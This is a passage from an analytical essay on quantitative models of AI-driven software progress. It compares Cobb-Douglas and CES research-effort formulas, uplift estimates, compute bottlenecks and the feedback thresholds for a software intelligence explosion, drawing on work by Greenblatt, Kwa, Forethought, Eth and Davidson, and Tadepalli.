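The same thing happens when research effort grows steadily. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show that software growth then settles at

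g_S = (λ/β) × g_R

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. In their main model, research effort consists entirely of experiment compute, which has grown so fast that they expect software growth to settle within months. From then on, S moves in step with R^(λ/β), as if research effort were one more factor in the product. This may be why formulas that multiply compute by headcount can fit historical data fairly well. They go wrong when an input suddenly changes pace, and also when staff numbers stay constant. The multiplier then adds nothing to growth, while a real research team continues to make discoveries.

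Some published formulas that multiply by headcount are more reasonable than they look, because their output is a rate. Douglas and Verstyuk multiply computing capital by headcount to explain the number of AI papers published each year. That number measures the speed of research, so it should rise as soon as there are more researchers. The same formula is harder to justify for their benchmark index, which measures how good AI has become.

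Uplift belongs in the rate for the same reason headcount does. How much uplift speeds up the growth of S depends on β and on whether limited experiment compute slows the researchers.

### What curve does a product give?

The growth rates of the three factors add up. If each factor grows exponentially, its growth rate is constant, so effective compute also grows exponentially, however many factors the product has. For instance, if compute grows 5.2× a year, investment 3.5×, and headcount and uplift 2× each, the four-way product grows 73× every year. This is far too fast at first because of the double counting, but a model in which uplift keeps raising the growth rate of S could still eventually overtake it.

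Effective compute accelerates only if growth in some factors speeds up by more than growth in the others slows down. Suppose AI help doubled the speed of software progress, from 0.48 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, while spending growth fell from 3.5× a year to 2%, the rate of an ordinary economy. Total growth would fall only from 1.19 to 1.14 orders of magnitude a year. The two changes would almost cancel out, so a chart of effective compute would barely show how much the causes of progress had changed.

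In the Direct Approach model, growth in spending and software can only stay constant or slow down. Its curve therefore bends downwards in the long run, and the model cannot capture any acceleration caused by AI. Epoch AI acknowledged that the model extrapolates trends in investment and technology without modelling the economic processes behind them, and that such models can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines.

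### When the factors depend on one another

Using a single number for S assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose capability, y, rises with the logarithm of training compute:

y = b + m × log C_T

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes software progress that raises the intercept, b, from progress that changes the slope, m. Raising b moves the whole line up. A model trained with the new method might match one trained with the old method on three times as much compute, whether the training run is small or large. S is then 3 at every scale, so multiplying it by compute is valid.

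If the new method has a steeper slope, m′, the lines move apart and the saving grows with scale. Setting the two capabilities equal and solving for the compute that the old method would need gives

S = q × C_T^(m′/m − 1)

where q is a constant. Effective compute is then proportional to C_T^(m′/m). If the new slope is 20% steeper, for example, a tenfold increase in training compute raises effective compute almost 16-fold. With training compute growing 5× a year, S would appear to grow by 38% a year although nobody had discovered anything new. If compute then stopped growing, this part of software progress would stop as well, while a forecast with a separate software curve would continue it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a change of slope of this kind when they compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models,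 with an older one.

They also found that software gains may not multiply with one another. Each improvement they tested saved some compute on its own, and multiplying the savings gave 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements saved only 7.9×. Estimating S by multiplying the published gains of many separate techniques could therefore overstate it by a factor of nearly three.

The factors can also share a cause. A developer with more money usually buys more compute for experiments as well as for training, so growth in spending raises the growth of S too. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of total R&D compute eventually halves the growth of software efficiency. At the rates given at the start of this section, total growth would then fall from 1.19 orders of magnitude a year to 0.60. A forecaster who treats software as independent would halve only the growth of training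 compute and get 0.84. The larger fall depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experiment compute is the only thing limiting research. If researchers or AI systems can make up for some of the missing compute, total growth would be between 0.60 and 0.84.

Other links work in the opposite direction. A developer who can't usefully train for longer may buy more chips, which would offset the slowdown from the limit on training time, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. The Direct Approach model leaves out these responses because it samples each factor separately. It also makes a run with slow spending growth as likely as any other to have fast software progress. If both depend on the same money, they will tend to be fast or slow together, and the range of plausible dates is wider than the simulation suggests.

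## Two views of how researchers and compute combine in research

Research takes labour and compute for experiments. Most forecasters use the same basic equation to turn research effort into software progress, but they disagree about how much effort a developer gets when labour grows much faster than compute, as it would if AI systems did most of the research.

### The research equation

Folding the constant k and the exponent λ into research effort shortens the earlier equation for software growth to

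dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to explain how whole economies grow. Paul Romer's 1990 model had made the growth rate of ideas proportional to the number of researchers:

(dA/dt) / A = δ × L_A

Here A is the stock of ideas, L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. A growing population supplies more researchers, so in Romer's model growth in income per person should itself keep speeding up. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that this did not happen in the twentieth century. To fit the evidence, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had modified Romer's model so that

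dA/dt = δ × L_A × A^φ

with φ below 1. Writing S for A, R for δ × L_A and β for 1 − φ gives the equation for software.

The exponent φ covers two opposite effects, which Jones (2004) illustrates in *Growth and Ideas*. Past discoveries may make researchers more productive, because they stand on the shoulders of earlier ones, or research may be like fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If β is between 0 and 1, a given effort adds more to S as S rises, but the percentage gain shrinks. If β is above 1, even the absolute gain shrinks. Computer chips fall in the first range. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, but Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that each doubling eventually took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That corresponds to a β of about 0.2.

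The growth rate of S is R / S^β, so doubling R at first doubles the speed of software progress. A forecaster therefore only needs to know how AI help changes R to work out how much it speeds up software progress today.

Jones's model does not include compute, but research effort in AI depends on both labour, U × L, and experiment compute, C_E. The arithmetic is simplest if L, C_E and R all equal 1 at the start, with no AI help. R is then how many times faster software research goes than at the start.

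### Multiplying the inputs

The Cobb-Douglas production function raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results:

R = (U × L)^a × C_E^(1−a)

A 1% increase in labour raises R by about a%, however much labour there already is. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles R.

Ryan Greenblatt used this form in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The question was what a fourfold uplift at Anthropic would mean if the staff's reports were accurate. With compute unchanged, software research speeds up by

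4^0.55 ≈ 2.14

Training compute also contributes to AI progress, and uplift doesn't directly make it grow any faster. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software and one third to larger training runs. Growth rates add, so overall progress speeds up by

(2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

Greenblatt rounds these results to 2.15 and 1.75. For overall progress to double, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. That requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

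The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible too, either way round.

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Software speed at fourfold uplift | Overall speed at fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21 |

Doubling overall progress takes a fourfold uplift with the highest labour exponent and a 21-fold uplift with the lowest. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing. If its staff had a fourfold uplift, a doubling would take about a 40-fold uplift, which in this model implies a labour exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that figure and suspects that Anthropic's survey did not measure uplift in this strict sense. He estimated the uplift at about 1.55, which would make software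 research 27% faster and overall progress 18% faster.

The result also depends on software's two-thirds share of progress. If training compute grows 5× a year, software must grow 25× a year to account for that share. This is within Epoch AI's range but well above its best guess of 10×. At 10×, software's share is 59%, and a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.67 times as fast. If software grows 3× a year, the same uplift makes overall progress only 1.46 times as fast.

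All these figures hold experiment compute fixed, although it is growing fast. Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR that some of its other staff disagree with, applies Greenblatt's exponents to both inputs. An uplift of about 3.5 doubles research effort. If experiment compute also grows eightfold, research effort rises by 2 × 8^0.45, or 5.1 times. Kwa describes this as progress going 5.1 times as fast, which is true only before ideas get harder to find. If S had risen ninefold in the meantime and β were 0.5, S^β would have tripled, and software would be growing only 1.7 times as fast as before.

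### When the scarcer input holds back the other

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If experiment compute fell by 90%, labour would have to grow 6.6-fold to keep research at the same speed. People who expect a compute bottleneck think substituting one input for the other gets much harder as the inputs become unbalanced, and becomes impossible beyond some point.

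The CES function can represent this:

R = [a × (U × L)^ρ + (1 − a) × C_E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so extra labour adds less and less unless compute grows too. As ρ approaches minus infinity, the function approaches a strict bottleneck, where only the scarcer input matters.

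At the starting point, where all inputs equal 1, the labour weight a has the same meaning as the Cobb-Douglas exponent, so a 1% increase in labour raises R by about a%, whatever ρ is. The curves therefore start with the same slope and separate as labour grows.

To find the ceiling, set L and C_E to 1 and let only uplift vary:

R = [a × U^ρ + (1 − a)]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, U^ρ shrinks towards zero as U grows. For example, with ρ = −2, a tenfold uplift makes U^ρ equal to 0.01. With unlimited labour the first term disappears, which leaves

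R_max = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With a labour weight of 0.55, ρ = −0.15 gives a ceiling of 0.45^(−6.67), or about 205. With ρ = −2, the ceiling is 0.45^(−0.5), or about 1.5. The table shows the speed of software research at different levels of uplift, with compute unchanged.

| Uplift | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.15 (σ = 0.87) | ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.07 | 1.44 |
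| 10 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 19 | 1.49 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 205 | 1.49 |

The value of −0.15 is close to the median estimate in the AI Futures Project's model. A ρ of −2, included for contrast, makes labour and compute much harder to substitute for each other. The same model also uses −2, but for how well one coding task can replace another.

At a fourfold uplift, the difference between Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.15 is only about 3%, far less than the effect of changing Greenblatt's exponents. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3 under Cobb-Douglas and 5.9 with ρ = −0.15. With ρ = −2, no uplift is enough, because even unlimited labour would speed up overall progress by only a third. If experiment compute then fell by more than about 33%, no amount of labour could make up for the loss.

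The ceiling on research effort, R_max, is proportional to experiment compute, C_E. Once labour is abundant, research effort therefore grows only as fast as compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this extreme case from the start, making research effort depend on compute alone.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the labour weight. With ρ still at −0.15, a weight of 0.3 gives a ceiling of 11 and a weight of 0.7 gives about 3,060. So even if someone knew ρ exactly, a ceiling of 205 would not be a meaningful prediction of how fast research could go.

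### Infinite compute

Thomas Kwa used Cobb-Douglas in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation*, a note that METR published in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's plausible range for ρ includes zero, so Kwa asked Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, why the group hadn't used Cobb-Douglas too. As Kwa recalls, Lifland objected that in a Cobb-Douglas model, infinite compute would give infinitely fast progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which Lifland found implausible.

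Kwa's first reply was that extremely fast progress might be realistic in that situation. With infinite compute, researchers might need only days or weeks to build superintelligent AI, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, developers might find algorithms in months that would take humans billions of years with today's compute. A CES function with ρ = −0.15 also limits the gain from compute alone. With labour unchanged and a labour weight of 0.55, infinite compute would make research about 54 times as fast, which is below the lower end of Kwa's guess. But nobody has evidence about infinite compute, so this exchange mostly shows how differently two informed people can judge the same extreme case.

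Kwa's second reply, which matters more for forecasting, is that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times over the period the model covers, so the curve's behaviour as the ratio approaches infinity makes little difference. The table supports this for a tenfold change, where Cobb-Douglas gives 3.5 and ρ = −0.15 gives 3.2. At a hundredfold change, the CES result is a third lower than the Cobb-Douglas one. The reply also depends on ρ being close to zero, because with ρ = −2 the curve is almost flat after a tenfold increase.

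### Do experiments set the pace?

The best argument for a compute bottleneck is that researchers have to test their ideas by training models. More or faster researchers can design better experiments and waste less compute, but only until there is little waste left. After that, progress would slow down if compute stayed fixed, because each further gain would take more experiments than the last. In the research equation, R would stay at its ceiling while S^β kept rising.

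*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out this argument and then disputes it. Its most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. The supply of experiments would then grow even with fixed compute, whereas the ceiling in the CES formula assumes a constant supply.

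A sceptic can answer that small experiments are a poor guide to the largest models. If only experiments that use, say, 1% of a developer's compute are informative, better software does not increase their number. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer of these near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, since research staff also grew a lot and could have hidden some of the effect.

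The statistical results also depend on how one defines compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour and compute are substitutes in its baseline model but complements when it considers frontier experiments.

Present methods suit a world in which skilled researchers are scarce. With vast amounts of AI labour, developers could also choose projects that need more thought and less compute. Lifland raises this possibility in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), but the model leaves it out. Forethought makes a similar point about whole economies, where labour and capital seem easier to substitute for each other in the long run than in the short run. One explanation is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast AI researchers might invent such methods within days or weeks.

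Forethought also uses the ceiling to judge which values of ρ are reasonable. A ρ of −2 and a labour weight of 0.55 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress by even 50%. That is hard to believe, because they could stop failing experiments early, get more from small ones and improve every part of the code. Forethought finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3 if labour and compute have equal weight. Its best guess is between −0.2 and 0. This reasoning relies on intuitions about a situation no one has seen, but ordinary estimates of ρ have a similar problem, because they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two.

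### The slow company

Greenblatt also argues against a strict bottleneck by imagining slower researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
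| Quality of staff | No better than today's median | Like today's | All world-class |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. It does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

SlowCorp would presumably achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain of at least ten times. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why making labour faster stops helping much at about human speed.

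The formulas give different answers here. Suppose only the speed of the researchers changes, with a labour weight of 0.55 and total compute unchanged.

| Formula | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 8.6 times less progress | 8.6 times more |
| ρ = −0.15 | 11 times less | 6.5 times more |
| ρ = −2 | 37 times less | 1.5 times more |

Under Cobb-Douglas, speeding researchers up by a given factor multiplies progress by as much as slowing them down by that factor divides it, and this is nearly true at ρ = −0.15. With ρ = −2, slowing researchers down greatly reduces progress, while speeding them up adds almost nothing, so today's companies would have to be very close to the point where extra labour stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same computers. If the aliens assumed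 that they were at that point, they would wrongly conclude that researchers as fast as humans would hardly help them.

However, today might be special because companies choose how much to spend on staff and on compute, and they will tend to avoid having far too much of either. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat. A farmer with the right amount of water would lose most of the crop with 100 times less, but would gain little from 100 times more.

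Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference in AI. Research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labour and compute are both useful only within a narrow range of ratios. Companies also can't hire human researchers who think 50 times as fast, so they have never been able to balance that kind of labour against compute. These arguments count strongly against ρ = −2. They give much less reason to choose between Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.15, which also allows both inputs to remain useful over a wide range.

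The comparison has other weak points. A week may be too short to start any serious project, so SlowCorp could do badly for reasons that don't imply AutomatedCorp would do well. Having a few excellent researchers may also matter more than having many researchers. Greenblatt partly allows for differences in scale by making SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is 50 times larger.

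### Faster researchers and extra staff

That adjustment is necessary because hiring more researchers helps less than making the existing ones faster. Greenblatt calls these two changes parallel and serial labour acceleration. Uplift, U, is the serial kind. With a tenfold uplift, one person can do ten rounds of running an experiment, learning from it and designing the next in the time one round used to take, as long as the computers run the experiments fast enough. Ten people can't split these rounds among themselves, because each round depends on the result of the one before. They can only explore ten ideas at once, with some duplication.

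A simple way to include this in the formulas is to replace U × L with U × L^p, where p is below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers roughly correspond to p = 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and p = 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Increasing staff fivefold then multiplies speed by 5^0.7, or 3.1, and increasing it a further 50-fold multiplies speed by only 50^0.3, or 3.2. To match a fourfold uplift by hiring, a company would need about 7 times as many people if p is 0.7, and about 100 times as many if p is 0.3.

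The same adjustment allows a rough check on the estimate for AutomatedCorp. Its staff work 50 times as fast, and their greater number counts as another factor of 3.2, so its labour input is about 160 times NormalCorp's. With this input, Cobb-Douglas with Greenblatt's exponents gives 16 times as much progress, and ρ = −0.15 gives about 10. Neither figure includes the higher quality of the staff, so a best guess of 20 is consistent with Cobb-Douglas and not far from the mild version of the bottleneck.

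It therefore matters whether a developer adds AI labour by running more copies of a model or by running each copy faster. Copies add parallel labour, so a thousand agents provide much less than a thousandfold uplift, even if each is as good as a human researcher.

Survey respondents can also mix up these quantities. If an employee says that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that does not imply a fourfold uplift, because without AI they would have chosen different work and skipped many of the tasks that were worth doing only because AI made them quick.

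The distinction also explains part of an apparent disagreement about how much labour matters. Kwa's February model gives labour 12–35% of the combined exponent on labour and compute, compared with Greenblatt's 55%. But Kwa's exponent applies to the amount of parallel labour, while Greenblatt's applies to serial speed. With p = 0.3, Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 becomes 0.165 for extra staff, which is 27% of the new total and within Kwa's range. With p = 0.7, labour's share is 46%, which is still above Kwa's range.

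## The view that AI acceleration is a feedback loop, not another factor

The formulas so far take uplift as a given number, such as fourfold. A forecast covering several years also has to account for changes in uplift. Uplift depends on how good the AI models are, which is what the research equation is supposed to predict. Feeding a separate uplift curve into the equation, as a forecaster might do with spending, would ignore this dependence.

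### Why uplift can't have its own curve

Suppose a forecaster projects uplift separately and expects it to double every year because it doubled last year. If growth in training compute then halves, models will improve more slowly and uplift should rise more slowly too, but the forecast will still show it doubling. If a breakthrough makes models improve faster than expected, the forecast will be too low.

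A consistent model makes uplift a function of effective compute, E. The simplest choice is a power law:

U = E^u

The exponent u is roughly the percentage by which uplift rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If u is 0.3, ten times as much effective compute doubles uplift. Research effort now determines how fast software efficiency rises, software efficiency is part of effective compute, and effective compute determines research effort, so the three have to be calculated together. The model becomes a differential equation, which relates how fast a quantity changes to its present level. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that this is the standard way to model feedback in physics, engineering and economics.

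### The feedback threshold

With the Cobb-Douglas form of research effort, the research equation becomes

dS/dt = (E^u × L)^a × C_E^(1−a) × S^(1−β)

To see what the loop does by itself, hold staff and every kind of compute fixed. Effective compute then rises only through S. Collecting the fixed quantities into a constant, k, and dividing by S gives

g_S = k × S^(au−β)

Better software speeds up research with strength au, and past gains slow it down with strength β. If au is below β, the growth rate falls as software improves, so growth is slower than exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If au is above β, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

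The table shows how far S rises in each case, starting from a growth rate of 3× a year.

| au − β | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.8× | 17× | 158× |
| 0 | 3× | 27× | 729× |
| +0.1 | 3.2× | 54× | 47,000× |

In the bottom row, S becomes infinite shortly after nine years. But after one year, the three results are too close for any existing measure of software progress to distinguish.

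In practice compute and staff are growing, which changes the case below the threshold. If all kinds of compute grow at rate g_C and staff at rate g_L, software growth settles at

g_S = [a × g_L + (1 − a + au) × g_C] / (β − au)

Suppose compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and staff by 0.3, with a at 0.5 and β at 0.9. Without feedback, software efficiency grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. With feedback, it grows by 1.05 if u is 0.6 and by 2.7 if u is 1.2. If u is 1.8, the denominator is zero and no steady rate exists. Below 1.8, feedback makes growth faster, but growth still ends up exponential. Progress accelerates during the move from the old rate to the new one, so a few years of acceleration do not prove that the loop has crossed the threshold.

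Many accounts of an intelligence explosion overlook the conditions a feedback loop needs to produce one. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set one off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replies that it may not, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or another bottleneck holds back the loop. The paper reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the transition at the point where feedback balances rising difficulty, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

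Cunningham and colleagues also give a general method for finding the threshold. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. In the equation above, software affects its own rate of improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through uplift, with an elasticity of au. The two elasticities add up to more than 1 exactly when au exceeds β.

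These elasticities can change as AI improves. With the CES function and a ρ of −0.15, labour's exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.38 at a hundredfold uplift, because fixed experiment compute increasingly limits research. If β were 0.4 and u were 1, the loop would start above the threshold and drop below it at an uplift of about 57.

Acceleration can also run out because AI helps with only part of the training process. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. They expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster, than in designing new model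 architectures.

### Automating research task by task

A power law for uplift is convenient, but it doesn't explain how AI helps. One explanation is that AI takes over some research tasks and leaves the rest to people. If AI does a share f of the work in no time, and staff move to what remains, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

This is the calculation behind the earlier figure of 1.35 for AI doing 26% of the work. Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. The same increase in automation has a much larger effect when most of the work is already automated. Going from 10% to 15% adds about 6% to the speed of research, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it.

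Making AI better at the tasks it already does has a limited effect. If AI does a fraction f of the work, s times as fast as people, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s). With 90% of the work automated, AI that is ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 5.3, and AI that is a hundred times as fast gives 9.2. The speed-up can't exceed 10 however fast the AI is, because people still have to do the last tenth of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

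The formula assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. Often researchers can partly make up for one kind of work with another, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and it lies between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this reduces to the simple formula. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so automating 90% of tasks could make research up to 100 times as fast.

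In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones uses a model of this kind to estimate how much unlimited machine intelligence would speed up research in general. Machines and other capital account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they do now, and σ were 0.5, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, research could go up to 4 times as fast, and if it took over 90% of them, up to 225 times. Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do often matters more than how well it does them. The conclusion depends on the field. Pure mathematics is nearly all thought, whereas drug development also needs laboratories and trials. AI research is in between because many of its ideas need testing on large numbers of chips.

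Automating a fixed share of tasks cannot sustain acceleration. If the automated share, f, stopped at 90%, research effort would reach its limit and rising difficulty would then slow progress. For the loop to continue, AI must either take over all the tasks or keep reducing the share left to people.

### Eth and Davidson on full automation

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen after AI had automated every research task, with the stock of chips held constant. Progress would jump at first because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer could use its training chips to run a huge number of AI researchers. Their argument is mainly about whether progress would then keep accelerating or fizzle out.

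They illustrate it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, compared with two months for the first doubling. The third takes four and a half months, so progress slows even though there are more researchers. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The infinite series of doublings then adds up to eight months, at which point software efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

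Progress continues at a constant rate if the number of papers required doubles each time the workforce doubles. Eth and Davidson express this with the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

This agrees with the threshold derived earlier. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the supply of AI labour is proportional to software, which amounts to setting u at 1. They also restore the exponent λ, for researchers duplicating one another's work. With compute fixed, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λa) times as long as the one before, and

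r = λa / β

Doublings therefore get shorter exactly when r is above 1. For a given r, a smaller λa makes the acceleration more gradual. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last when λa is 1, and 93% as long when λa is 0.3. So limits on how well researchers work in parallel can greatly delay an explosion even when r stays above 1.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r were 3 instead, the doubling times would shrink so fast that the formula would reach infinity in 81 days.

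r is useful partly because researchers can estimate it before full automation, from how fast software improved as the number of human researchers grew. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs, an explosion should follow once better algorithms supply those inputs.

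But the number of chips was also growing throughout that history, so some of the progress this method attributes to researchers may have come from having more compute for experiments. Larger computers also let researchers try new kinds of algorithms, and the easy discoveries this made possible would run out if hardware stopped growing. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to account for both problems, and the resulting range includes values above and below 1.

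Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because software running on a fixed number of chips can improve only so far. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at that limit. Then a loop that starts with an r of 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the possible doublings. Software would keep improving, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

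### Tadepalli's two conditions

To use a single r, Eth and Davidson have to express an improvement in ability as an equivalent increase in the number of AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that ability and numbers are not interchangeable. If they were, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

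Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

1 − f = A^(−μ)

X = c × A^η

X is the supply of AI labour from a fixed stock of inference compute, and c is a constant. The exponent μ describes how quickly the human share of tasks shrinks as technology improves, and η how quickly the supply of AI labour grows. Technology advances according to the earlier research equation, with λ included and A in place of S. With human staff and compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if two conditions hold:

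λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

Each condition comes from a limit on research effort. Effort can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which grows as A^η once AI does most of the work. The tasks left to people also limit effort, and this limit grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)). The difficulty of further progress grows as A^β. Both limits must grow faster than this difficulty, so the outcome depends on the slower-growing one.

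For example, suppose λ is 1, β and σ are both 0.5, and technology has advanced a hundredfold. Research effort must then have risen tenfold just to keep the growth rate constant.

| | Rise in AI labour | Rise in the limit from human tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only efficiency improves fast (η = 1, μ = 0.1) | 100× | 2.5× | Slows down |
| Only capability improves fast (η = 0.2, μ = 0.5) | 2.5× | 100× | Slows down |
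| Both improve fast (η = 1, μ = 0.5) | 100× | 100× | Speeds up |

When only efficiency improves fast, AI does vast amounts of work on the tasks it can do, but progress is held up until people finish the others. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve least come to dominate the total cost. When only capability improves fast, AI can do nearly everything, but the amount of AI labour barely grows. The developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, which leaves less AI labour for each. Past a certain point, people go back to tasks that AI could do because there isn't enough AI labour, and automating more tasks doesn't fix the shortage.

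The capability condition is easier to meet when tasks can replace one another. With σ at 0.5, μ needs to be only half as large as with σ at zero.

In the model, an explosion is possible even though AI never automates research completely. People always have some tasks left, but their share can shrink fast enough that the limit these tasks place on progress keeps rising. If AI did automate research completely, the capability condition would no longer apply. That would leave the efficiency condition, which is Eth and Davidson's condition with r equal to λη/β.

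Tadepalli uses "capability" narrowly. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, the gain counts as efficiency, even if the task is choosing research directions and AI surpasses every human at it. The objection about students and Radford therefore still applies within each task, where enough mediocre work can replace excellent work. The model also leaves out experiment compute. Adding a fixed amount of it in Cobb-Douglas form would multiply the left side of both conditions by labour's exponent, making them harder to meet. Without that adjustment, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is close to its threshold and capability is probably well above its own.

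### The time each round takes

All these equations treat feedback as continuous, but developers improve AI in steps. They design a model, train it, and only then use it to help build the next one. Ord shows that this changes the mathematics. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dx/dt = x², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If x instead increases by x² at the end of each round, and every round takes the same time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That growth is superexponential, but x stays finite however many rounds there are. A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero.

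Training is an obstacle to this feedback loop because it can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, developers could train in a third of the time and still have ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results hardly changed.

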